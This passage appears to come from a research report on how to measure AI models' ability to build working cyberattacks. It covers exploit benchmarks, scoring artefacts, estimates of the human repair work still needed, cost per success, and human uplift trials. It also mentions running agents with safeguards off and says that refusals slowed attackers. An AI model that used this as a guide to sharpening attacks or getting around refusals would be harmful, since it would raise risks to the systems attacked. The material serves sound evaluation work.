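Lee and Brumley's checks are precise partly because they fit one engine, so another engine would need its own checks. To cover many kinds of software, *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) uses an AI judge and four general levels: no evidence, triggered, exploited and compromised. "Exploited" requires a significant effect that the attacker controls, such as stolen data, and "compromised" requires full or nearly full control.

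FORGE is a group of AI agents that work in sequence. One writes a small web application around the real vulnerable component, and another attacks the application. After every action, a judge checks what the tools returned, the application's source code and the state of the server. It ignores the attacking agent's account of its success. Once the attack reaches a level, that level stays on the record.

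Shaikh tried 603 flaws. For 179 of them the agents never produced a working application, so those failures say nothing about how hard the flaw is to exploit. The other 424 came out as follows:

| Level | Flaws | Share of 424 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 15 | 3.5% |
| Triggered | 81 | 19.1% |
| Exploited | 295 | 69.6% |
| Compromised | 33 | 7.8% |

A pass/fail result from this table depends on where the pass mark is set. The system succeeds 96% of the time if the mark is "triggered" and 8% of the time if it is "compromised". Shaikh also barred some types of flaw from the top level, on the grounds that they can't lead to full compromise. Excluding those types from the calculation raises the share at the top level to 10.5%.

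An audit of 91 of the judge's verdicts found adequate evidence for 92%. Of the rest, six were borderline and one was probably too high. That accuracy is reasonable, and the small test applications are a bigger weakness. They had no logins, firewalls or limits on repeated requests, and the agent that wrote them was told to make each level reachable. An "exploited" verdict therefore means that the attack is possible under favourable conditions, as Shaikh acknowledges.

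AI judges can also score drafts. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare exploits drafted by 17 models, on eight criteria covering qualities such as correctness and reproducibility. Such scores help compare many drafts with little effort, but they are weak evidence that a draft works unless somebody also runs it. The convincing fakes that VulnCheck kept rejecting would be a good test for these judges.

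A benchmark can give credit only for completed tasks and still show where failed attempts stopped. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* divides each of 100 web-hacking tasks into four steps but counts a task as solved only if the agent proves all four. In late November 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 tasks.

### Averages and conditional rates

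Averaging results across tiers can hide a large difference in how many takeovers models complete. ExploitBench has five tiers and 41 flaws, so its table has 205 cells. GPT-5.5 fills 41 + 27 + 13 + 2 + 1 = 84 of them, or 41%, and Mythos Preview fills 41 + 37 + 35 + 21 + 18 = 152, or 74%. On this measure GPT-5.5 looks a little more than half as capable as Mythos Preview, yet it completed no takeovers and Mythos Preview completed 18.

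Nearly half of GPT-5.5's 84 points come from the lowest tier, and the patch nearly shows how to reach it. Without that tier, the averages are 26% for GPT-5.5 and 68% for Mythos Preview. Scores also depend on what is counted and which runs are included. AppSec Adventures' blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) quotes the scoreboard's average for Mythos Preview as 9.55 checks out of 16, or 60%. That average counts individual checks across all runs, whereas the tier table uses the best of three runs and gives the model 74%. If only complete takeovers count, the model scores 44%.

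A model's tier average can rise even as it achieves fewer of the most serious results. With coaching, Mythos Preview's average rose from 74% to 78% while its takeovers fell from 18 to 16. GPT-5.5's average also rose, from 41% to 47%, but it lost its only top-tier result.

Conditional rates are more informative. Each one gives the share of flaws that reached one tier and then reached the next.

| Step | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
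|---|---|---|---|
| From reaching the code to triggering the fault | 27/41 = 66% | 24/41 = 59% | 37/41 = 90% |
| From triggering to limited control | 13/27 = 48% | 12/24 = 50% | 35/37 = 95% |
| From limited to wide control | 2/13 = 15% | 0/12 = 0% | 21/35 = 60% |
| From wide control to complete takeover | 0/2 = 0% | no cases | 18/21 = 86% |

The sandbox now stands out as the obstacle for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and as the hardest step even for Mythos Preview. The rates also multiply to give the overall result, which makes them one basis for estimating success from milestones. For Mythos Preview:

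37/41 × 35/37 × 21/35 × 18/21 = 18/41 ≈ 44%

In a product, one zero makes the whole result zero. In an average, good scores on easy steps can cover for it.

Suppose GPT-5.5 became as good as Mythos Preview at the last two steps and didn't improve at the others. Of its 13 flaws with limited control, about 8 would reach wide control and about 7 would end in complete takeovers. Its tier average would rise to 47%. Coaching produced the same average without any takeovers, so an assessor who saw only the average couldn't distinguish a model with about seven working exploits from one with none.

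GPT-5.5's 15% rate is based on two successes out of 13 flaws. If those flaws were a random selection, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%, so the difference from Opus 4.7's 0% may be due to chance. Agents can also pass checks out of order, so dividing one total by another only approximates the true conditional rate.

The success rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview's rate at the sandbox is close to 100%, but they count only the 21 flaws where the model had already got through, which makes a high rate inevitable. Their table gives 21 out of 35, or 60%. The rate for single runs is lower still, at 41%, since 99 runs gained limited control and 41 gained wide control. The 60% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who has three tries, and the 41% rate for an attacker who has only one.

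### Separate parts and unreliable code

Two of Lee and Brumley's scoring rules distort the picture in opposite directions.

The generous rule gives credit for parts that the agent never joined together. Once an agent passes a check, it keeps the credit for the rest of the run, even if its next program fails that check. The instructions tell agents that they don't need to preserve earlier successes. The best-of-three score then combines checks passed in separate runs. If one program reads memory in the first run and a different program changes memory in the third, the flaw can get credit for both, even though no single program did both.

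The rule is reasonable because human exploit developers also build and test parts separately. But someone who received these files would still have to combine them, and a tier total doesn't show how much work that would take. This is less of a problem for complete takeovers, because one program has to work from start to finish.

In older tests, models often produced correct parts of an exploit without combining them. In early 2025 the security company Forescout tried about 50 models on simple hacking exercises, and 93% of the models it counted failed the harder exploit task. Four of the downloadable models produced correct fragments of the easier exploit, spread over several runs. Forescout judged that an attacker would need significant expertise to assemble them. Those models are long out of date, but any score that adds up separate successes still leaves out the expertise needed to combine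 them.

The strict rule screens out unreliable code. The grader runs each submission three times, with the memory arranged differently each time, and gives credit for a control or takeover check only if the code passes all three times. In 429 submissions, agents had written a fixed memory address into the code, and none earned credit for it.

The rule also rejects code that works some of the time. An exploit that succeeds on half of its runs has a 1 in 8 chance of passing three in a row, but an attacker who can try it three times has a 7 in 8 chance of at least one success. Both figures assume independent runs, and the second also assumes that a failure doesn't alert the victim. Lee and Brumley accept that they give unreliable exploits too little credit. Agents can partly get around the rule, perhaps unintentionally, because they may submit as often as they like. With ten submissions, the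 same exploit would pass at least once about 74% of the time.

Whether the strict rule is right depends on the threat model. Cheng and colleagues note that a real attack may allow only one attempt, which makes a reliable exploit much more valuable. They describe how Mythos Preview built an exploit that nearly always worked for a flaw whose public exploits depended on luck. The BlueKeep attackers did not need that reliability, because they could tolerate losing the machines that crashed.

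The two errors don't predictably cancel out. Credit for separate parts mostly inflates results for the middle tiers, while the demand for reliability lowers results for every tier from limited control upwards. An assessor with access to the files can correct for both by taking the best single program from each run, executing it perhaps 20 times and reporting how often it reaches each tier.

### Whether 80% of the steps means 80% of the danger

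An exploit that has passed four of the five tiers has completed 80% of the steps. It poses 80% of the danger only if each step adds the same amount of danger, regardless of the attacker or their goal. The ExploitBench results contradict that assumption in several ways.

What counts as working again depends on the attacker's aim. Completing two of the five tiers, or 40% of the steps, may be enough to crash a browser tab, but running the attacker's own code takes all five. Even after a full score, the attacker has more to do. Cheng and colleagues compare a complete takeover of V8 to control of one browser tab, and Lee and Brumley did not grade adding a useful payload, avoiding detection or coping with an unknown browser version. The browser exploit might be only the first step in an attack on a whole network, which other tests measure.

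Among attempts that have got equally far, the chance of finishing also varies widely with the model that continues the work. Mythos Preview gained limited control on 35 flaws and completed takeovers on 18 of them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gained limited control on 25 between them and completed none in the main runs. All these attempts had passed three of the five tiers.

On one flaw, GPT-5.5 passed 15 of the 16 checks (94%) in one run and failed only the last, so a pass/fail rule would give that run no credit. The same model, running in Codex, completed the takeover through the same flaw in 165 turns for $17.80, so the partial exploit was practically finished for anyone who could use Codex with the safeguards off.

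People could presumably close some of these gaps too. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, called the public models of the time "increasingly useful accelerators for skilled researchers" on hard targets, though no substitute for elite exploit developers. This informed opinion seems plausible, but neither ExploitBench nor ExploitGym tested whether a person could complete a stalled exploit.

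The steps also take unequal effort. On average, Mythos Preview passed the first check for reaching the code at turn 63, gained limited control at turn 139 and gained wide control at turn 206. Lee and Brumley write that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the one before, but their own averages rise far more slowly. However, each average includes only the runs that reached that step. If a model never gets past the sandbox, what it would need to do so is unknown, and could be anything from a few more dollars to a new generation of models.

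Partial scores have worked better as an early warning. In May, GPT-5.5 and three other public models could gain limited control on a good number of flaws but almost never got further. Lee and Brumley took Mythos Preview's success as a sign that public models would follow. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the same flaws and had taken over the engine through some newer ones. This is a single case, and memory of old flaws may have helped. But someone who had tracked only complete takeovers would have seen almost none from the public models in May and had little reason to prepare.

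## Measuring the work left for a person

ExploitBench can show that an exploit stopped at the browser's sandbox, but not how long a person would need to get it past. To measure the remaining work, an assessor can count the hints an agent needs, time the repair, calculate what each success costs, or run a trial in which people try to complete the exploit. These methods can give very different results for the same output because most of them leave out part of the repair work.

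### Help in bits

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to estimate how often AI agents would complete dangerous tasks that they nearly always failed. In one of their methods, *expert best-of-N*, the model writes N possible next actions at each step, and the software lists them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first action that looks like progress.

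An expert gives the agent more help by picking an action further down the agent's list. The method therefore counts picking the *i*-th action as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the agent would have made that choice alone, so the chance is 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), or 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These chances add up to 1 over an endless list, as probabilities should.

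Suppose the expert picks the first, third and second actions on a three-step task. The help comes to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits, and the estimated chance of success without the expert is:

1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144 ≈ 0.7%

The formula underestimates the chance of success when steps are easy. If a task has ten steps and the expert picks the first action every time, the estimate is (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024, or about 0.1%, even if every action on every list would have worked. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 a trivial eight-step task of repeatedly doubling a number. The model succeeded in 96% of its unaided runs, but the expert method's estimate was 0.4%.

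Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could reliably convert bits into a success rate. If an agent that nearly always fixes a certain bug must also print "hello world" afterwards, the extra step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the chance of success. With enough such steps, the easy task has as many bits as a task the agent almost never completes, so the same number of bits would have to correspond to two very different success rates.

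Bits are also a poor measure of effort, because picking one of the model's proposed actions might take an expert five seconds or a day of reading. The expert can't choose any other action, so if none of the proposed ones would help, the method doesn't measure the work of thinking of a better one.

### Milestones

Phuong and colleagues brought in the expert only when a simpler method failed. That method splits the task into milestones and estimates the chance of reaching each one from the one before. The agent starts each stage as if it had completed the earlier stages, using either a human-written solution or one of its own successful runs. The overall estimate is the product:

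P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone after reaching the first.

If an agent succeeds at the three stages of a task 80%, 5% and 75% of the time, it completes the whole task 3% of the time. In 20 full runs it would probably never succeed, and it would reach the last stage only about once, so the assessor would learn almost nothing about that stage. Testing each stage separately 20 times is much more informative.

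The stage rates also show where a person's help would help most. If a person completes the middle stage and the agent handles the others as well as before, the chance of success rises from 3% to 60%. Completing the last stage instead raises it only to 4%.

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten short, harmless tasks, with 100 full runs of each. At first they counted a run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, and nine of the ten actual success rates fell within the 97.5% confidence intervals of the milestone estimates. When they switched to outcome-based grading, which counts any run that ends with the right answer, seven of the ten actual rates were above the intervals. The product covers only one route through the task, and the agents had also reached right answers by other routes.

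The table shows five of the ten tasks, with outcome-based grading.

| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Debug a script and use its result | 40% | 36% | 5% |
| Modify and run a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

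An attacker cares only about the outcome, so outcome-based grading is the right comparison for misuse. By that measure, a milestone product is likely to underestimate the success rate whenever an attack can succeed by more than one route. The bottom row is the most worrying because it covers the only one of the ten tasks on which agents rarely succeeded, and both methods were meant for such tasks. The milestone estimate for that task was about 30 times too low, although the actual rate is based on only three successes.

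For outputs that mainly lack information, an assessor can count the missing facts. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each. Agents almost never passed without them. With all the information restored, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to notice the gaps itself and ask, it solved 39%. (The "human" who answered its questions was another language model with a list of the answers.)

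An output that scores close to zero without human help may need about four more facts to work. But somebody has to notice which facts are missing, because the agent often won't ask for them. A count of missing facts is easier to understand than a number of bits, as long as the assessor also records how hard each fact is to get.

### Repair time

The most natural unit for repair work is hours. One person gets the output working, another person of the same skill does the whole task from scratch, and the assessor divides the first person's time by the second's.

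METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports estimates of the work left for a person on ordinary software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests in 38% of runs. METR then reviewed 15 of the results by hand, judged that none was good enough to merge into the project, and estimated how long a person would need to fix each one. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to write the code themselves.

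| AI-written code | Estimated repair time | Share of the 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 results | 42 minutes | 54% |
| The 4 that passed the tests | 26 minutes | 33% |
| The 11 that failed the tests | about 48 minutes | about 61% |

The last row follows from the other two. METR calls its estimates very rough, and four results are a tiny sample.

These times include work that an attacker would skip. All four results that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its main function. Someone who needs a program to work once could probably have used the other three as they were. The 11 failures are a better guide to an attacker's work because the main function was wrong in every one, though part of the 48 minutes would still have been spent tidying up.

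In a larger follow-up, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. To measure that strictness, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without revealing which were which. The maintainers approved 68% of these human-written changes. An assessor of attack code could likewise mix in programs known to work, because a harsh reviewer could otherwise make a capable model look harmless.

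Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that the exact numbers are unstable but is confident that the tests greatly overstate the result. Current agents may well do better, because Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study and no model could revise its work after a rejection.

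Some of the rejections concerned style, which matters to a maintainer but not to an attacker. Others concerned code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem, and an attacker would have to fix many of those faults. Reviewers of attack code therefore need their own list of requirements. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark that could serve as a model. The benchmark combines hidden tests with a list of requirements written by maintainers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. For attack code, the list would come from the threat model and leave out documentation and style.

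The ratio of repair time to writing time works only for people who could do the whole task themselves. A beginner who would never finish from scratch has no writing time to divide by, but may gain the most from a nearly finished output.

### Cost per success

An attacker doesn't have to repair a faulty output if the model will produce a working one after enough tries. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, proposes this measure:

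expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

In one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $224 on average ($3.81 ÷ 0.017). In another, it had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded more often, in 4.16% of runs, but each run cost $40.18, so each success cost about $965, over four times as much. Irregular says assessors should treat challenges with costs this manageable as practically solved.

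Irregular recommends the measure for attackers who can try many targets at little risk, and not for a spy with one well-guarded target.

Prices also change quickly. Irregular notes that a success costing $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests also reporting the number of tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

If a model never succeeds, the formula divides by zero. The assessor should instead state how much the tests cost, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence than failure after $2. The assessor can also calculate a lower limit on the cost of a success. If 100 runs at $4 each all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, at the 95% confidence level, so a success might cost as little as $135.

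The formula leaves out the time a person spends finding the success. At a success rate of 1.7%, there are about 59 runs for each one that works. If a success is obvious, as when the program returns a secret string, sorting the runs takes no effort. If a person needs ten minutes to check each output, checking all 59 takes almost ten hours.

### Mending or generating again

If each try independently has the same chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At a success rate of 10%, the chance that at least one of 30 tries works is 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%. An attacker who can easily tell which tries work has little reason to debug the others.

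The 10% has to be the success rate for the particular task, but benchmarks usually report an average over many tasks. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies the formula to each problem with its own *p*, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average doesn't show how much success rates vary between tasks. In an extreme case, a model with an average of 10% could always succeed on one task in ten and never on the rest, so thirty tries would still solve only 10% of the tasks.

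Real results can come close to that extreme. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, with an average success rate of 19.5%. If every task had had that rate, eight tries would have solved 82% of them. The agent actually solved 45 tasks (35%) at least once, including 10 that it solved every time, and failed all eight times on the other 83. On those 83, a person would probably have done better to start debugging than to keep rerunning the agent.

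Repeated tries also help only if the attacker can recognise a failure. Suppose 10% of outputs work, and a quick test accepts all of those but also 20% of the faulty ones. Then 28% of outputs pass, and only 10 ÷ 28 = 36% of those work. Generating more outputs doesn't improve that share. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit with real programs. When they counted accepting a faulty program as a loss, the best number of tries was often below ten. The models they tested are old, but the arithmetic applies to new ones too. The automatic check in Gezgin and colleagues' Java experiment also accepted many faulty programs.

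If the attacker can test only on the real target, a failed attempt can alert the victim. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting the victim, who then blocks the attacker. The chance of success within 30 tries is about 68%, compared with 96% if failures never alerted the victim.

An AI can also repair its own code, but the evidence is mixed on whether this works better than starting again. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared five fresh tries with one try followed by up to four repairs on standard programming exercises. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the exercises with repairs and 90.9% with fresh tries, and repairing used about half as many tokens. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did better with fresh tries, solving 79.9% against 76.8% with repairs. Across all seven models in the study, the models fixed about 77% of errors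 in which the code used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which it ran and gave a wrong answer.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that the smallest models did worse when they saw their failed program. They tended to copy it, writing nearly the same program again in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The disadvantage almost disappeared in the largest model tested, which was still small by current standards.

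*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of programs that control robots, found that models fixed 18 percentage points more of the failures with one kind of feedback than with fresh attempts. Feedback from a different run of the same task worked almost as well, so the models may have gained more from general information about the task than from a diagnosis of the specific failure.

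Repair seems to help more as models improve, but none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. An assessor should try both methods with the same budget and report the better result, since an attacker can choose either.

A person can help without writing any code. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had GPT-4 repair faulty programs using either its own explanation of the fault or one from a human programmer. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. GPT-4 is long out of date and the gap may have shrunk. But the experiment shows that someone who can diagnose a fault can leave writing the fix to the model, so an attacker may need a narrower skill than the ability to write exploits.

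An attacker can decide whether to debug a failed output or generate a new one by comparing the cost per success. Suppose each new attempt costs $4 and works 10% of the time, for an average of $40 per success. If a programmer charges $50 for an hour of debugging and succeeds 80% of the time, debugging costs $62.50 per success, so generating again is cheaper. But if someone at the same hourly rate needs ten minutes to check each new attempt, generating costs about $123 per success, and debugging is cheaper.

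### A repair trial

An assessor has to watch people work to measure everything they must do, including finding the fault. In a repair trial, the assessor randomly assigns people of a stated skill level to two groups. One group receives the AI's output and tries to make it work, while the control group attempts the same task without the output. Both groups get the same time limit and tools, including other AI models if the threat model allows them.

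The assessor records whether each person finished and how long they took. Some people will never finish, and leaving them out can reverse the result. The figures below are invented for a trial with a 40-hour limit.

| | Received the output | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 20 |
| Finished | 12 | 5 |
| Average time of those who finished | 22 hours | 15 hours |
| Average time, counting everyone else as 40 hours | 29 hours | 34 hours |

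The completion rates, 60% with the output and 25% without it, are a fairer measure of its effect than the average times in the third row, and they give an uplift ratio of 2.4. The average time is seven hours longer with the output because slower people were also able to finish. In the control group, only the five most capable people finished, and they were naturally quick. The last row also shows a benefit, although 40 hours is only a minimum for people who never finished.

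With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 35-percentage-point difference in completion rates runs from about 6 to 64 points. The trial would show that the output helped but would reveal very little about how much.

In a trial with people, the control group needs as much time on the task, and tools as good, as the group that receives the AI output. Otherwise, almost any output would look useful. The choice of comparison also changed the result for Verma's smallest model. After seeing its failed programs and their test results, the model solved 12 percentage points more exercises than on its first try, but 6 points fewer than with the same number of fresh tries.

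Participants should also receive several of the model's outputs, drawn at random. If everyone repairs the same file, the result may depend on one unusually easy bug. If the real output would be too dangerous to hand out, the assessor can substitute a harmless task with similar faults, though the result's reliability then depends on how closely the faults match.

Selective participation can bias a trial. In a follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers, METR (2026) found that some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. In a repair trial, the organisers can avoid part of this problem by assigning the tasks themselves and analysing everyone in the group they were first assigned to, including those who give up.

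If an expert estimates the repair time in place of a trial, they will usually underestimate it when they already know the answer. For example, the archive program from earlier checks its copies by comparing only the file names. A programmer who is told this can correct it in ten minutes. Without the hint, the same programmer might run the program on a few photographs, see no errors and start the real transfer. The expert's estimate of ten minutes would cover the correction but not the work of discovering that anything was wrong.

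False leads take time as well. Suppose a fault has four plausible causes, each takes three hours to test, and the fix takes 15 minutes. An expert who already knows the cause will estimate 15 minutes for the repair. Someone who tests the causes in random order will need about seven and three-quarter hours on average.

METR's repair estimates may be too low, because its reviewers compared the AI's code with the finished human version. They estimated that fixing code that passed the tests would take about a third of the original time, which suggests a large saving. But in METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced developers on similar projects took longer when they used AI. The trial measured everything the developers did with AI, not just repairs, so the two results don't strictly conflict. Still, they are a good reason to treat an estimate from an expert who has seen the answer as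 a minimum, and to time at least a few people who haven't seen it.

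## Which attackers can finish the job: trials and recorded cyberattacks

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the American research organisation RAND gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, commissioned the trial to learn how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) found little clear evidence that AI helped them complete an attack.

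Participants used the models as chatbots, so they had to apply the models' advice and code to the target themselves, notice when something failed and decide what to do next. The results therefore reflect a good deal of repair work, although this was not a repair trial, because nobody was given a faulty exploit to fix.

### RAND's trial

The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that follows an attack from start to finish. RAND randomly assigned people to a group with access to AI or a control group without it. The skill tiers separated novices from technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

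Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The tiers did differ on the easiest chain, and in how quickly people finished the challenges they completed.

| Estimated effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

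Most of the completion estimates, and the difference in speed, were statistically insignificant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them. In a trial of this size, even an 18-point difference can be uncertain. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and that 12 finished the chain with AI and 5 without it. The difference would be 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 36. The comparison between tiers is even less certain. If the estimate for technical participants were as uncertain as the one for novices, the 13-point gap between the tiers would have a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

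The trial doesn't rule out that AI affected whether people completed a whole attack, but any effect was too small or too variable to detect with 157 participants. The trial could hardly have detected an effect on the harder chains, because almost nobody in either group completed them and the completion rate doesn't measure how close people came.

The setting also held some participants back. Half of those with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up requests, so refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the AI group. An attacker using a downloadable model with its safeguards removed wouldn't have that problem. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants had eight hours for the challenges, and that a 2026 coding agent could later solve all of them with little guidance.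 The human results are best read as a measurement of 2025 chatbots.

### Help with starting and help with finishing

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this *onboarding* uplift, in which AI gives people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, so more of them get properly started. *Execution* uplift would instead improve their chances at every step.

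Both can produce the same completion rate. The table below uses invented numbers for 100 novices who attempt a chain of four questions. Each number shows how many novices answer that question correctly.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| With onboarding uplift only | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| With execution uplift after question 1 | 40 | 25 | 16 | 10 |

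In both AI rows, twice as many people finish as without AI. With onboarding uplift, anyone who reaches question 3 still has the same 50% chance of getting past it. With execution uplift (the last row), the chance is 64%. Repair work mostly comes after the start, when something that ought to work doesn't, so execution uplift is the kind that would turn partially working outputs into attacks. Onboarding uplift would mainly increase the number of people who get a partially working output at all.

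Onboarding changes who reaches the later questions. If AI helps less skilled people get past question 1, the AI group at question 3 will be less skilled on average than the control group at that question. AI could then be helping with execution even if both groups succeed at the same rate from there on. An assessor with the individual results could check for this by comparing people who had similar skills before the trial.

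A criminal who expects to make money may need less encouragement than a volunteer facing an unfamiliar task, so if AI mostly kept volunteers from giving up, the trial could overstate its value to criminals. The trial could also understate that value, because real attackers can spend more than eight hours.

### What people did with code that failed

A smaller study looked more closely at how people deal with faulty AI output. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 players through a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. The 17 challenges were new, so no solutions were available online. Players could use an AI assistant that recorded their conversations, and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages.

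Players said that code that didn't work, false statements, bad reasoning and refusals wasted their time. They trusted AI less after the contest, and trust fell more among those who knew more about such contests, which would make sense if they were better at spotting faults. However, the researchers suspect that some of the supposedly incomplete answers were usable and that the players couldn't carry them out.

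Less expert players often responded to failure by "answer shopping", repeating a request until the output looked better instead of fixing what they had. This can be reasonable in a contest, because submitting the flag immediately shows whether an answer is right. More expert players supplied technical details about the problem and got better results.

Skill with AI partly made up for missing security knowledge. Some players with little contest expertise but a lot of practice using AI on security problems scored competitively, while players with intermediate expertise and little AI practice solved few challenges. A few beginners used the assistant to learn concepts they lacked, then solved problems they could not otherwise have approached.

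These patterns come from very few people. Only three of the 41 players counted as experts, and with four levels of contest expertise and four of AI expertise, each combination has fewer than three players on average. The players also reported their own expertise. Still, the study is a good reason to record an attacker's practice with AI separately from their hacking skill, since a single label such as "intermediate" would have hidden the difference.

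### Why a contest is weaker evidence than a trial

The largest comparison comes from a contest that Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, held in November 2025. Over 72 hours, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents under human oversight attempted at least one of 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, published in March 2026, reports that 441 of the human teams and 87 of the AI teams solved one or more. The AI teams' advantage was smaller among the top-ranked teams.

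| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

The data can't establish that AI helps weak attackers most, because teams chose for themselves whether to use it. People who enter a contest with a working set of agents may be better programmers than the average entrant, or more determined, and those differences could account for some of the 3.2. RAND avoided this problem by assigning people at random, so its trial of 157 people is better evidence about the effect of AI than data from more than a thousand self-selected teams.

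The skill groups are a second problem. Hack The Box based them on positions in the contest itself, which AI may have changed. A mediocre team that AI lifted into the top 5% counts as elite. Unlike RAND's labels, which describe the participants, these describe the results that the comparison is supposed to explain. The company also treats the figure for all teams as evidence about early-career staff and the figure for the top 25% as evidence about mid-career staff, though a ranking doesn't show anyone's experience. If it took the top 5% of AI teams separately, its elite tier contained six of them.

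Ratios also tend to shrink when people already have a high success rate. If a human team solves 60% of the challenges, the ratio can be at most 1.67, because no team can solve more than 100%. Raising a success rate from 5% to 15% triples it but adds only 10 percentage points, while raising it from 50% to 80% multiplies it by only 1.6 but adds 30 points. An assessor estimating how many more attacks would succeed needs the difference in percentage points.

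Even the headline ratio depends on how it is calculated. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing changes the rates to roughly 20% and 7%, a ratio of about 2.7. Hack The Box gets 3.2 by averaging the ratios for individual challenges, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few humans solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solved one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solved another, the average ratio would be 5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate would be only about twice as high.

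Reports of the teams' speed also conflict. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster by median time among all teams that solved a challenge. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Means and medians can differ when a few teams take very long, but neither account explains the conflict, so the average speed is best left out of a rating. Both report that the top AI teams were several times faster than the top human teams.

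### Six hundred firewalls and a pile of failures

Real attackers can choose their targets, which no trial or contest allowed. Amazon's investigators got an unusually full view of one attacker who did so. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices, which control traffic into a network, had management pages open to the internet and weak passwords with no second check, so the attacker didn't need to exploit a flaw in the firewalls.

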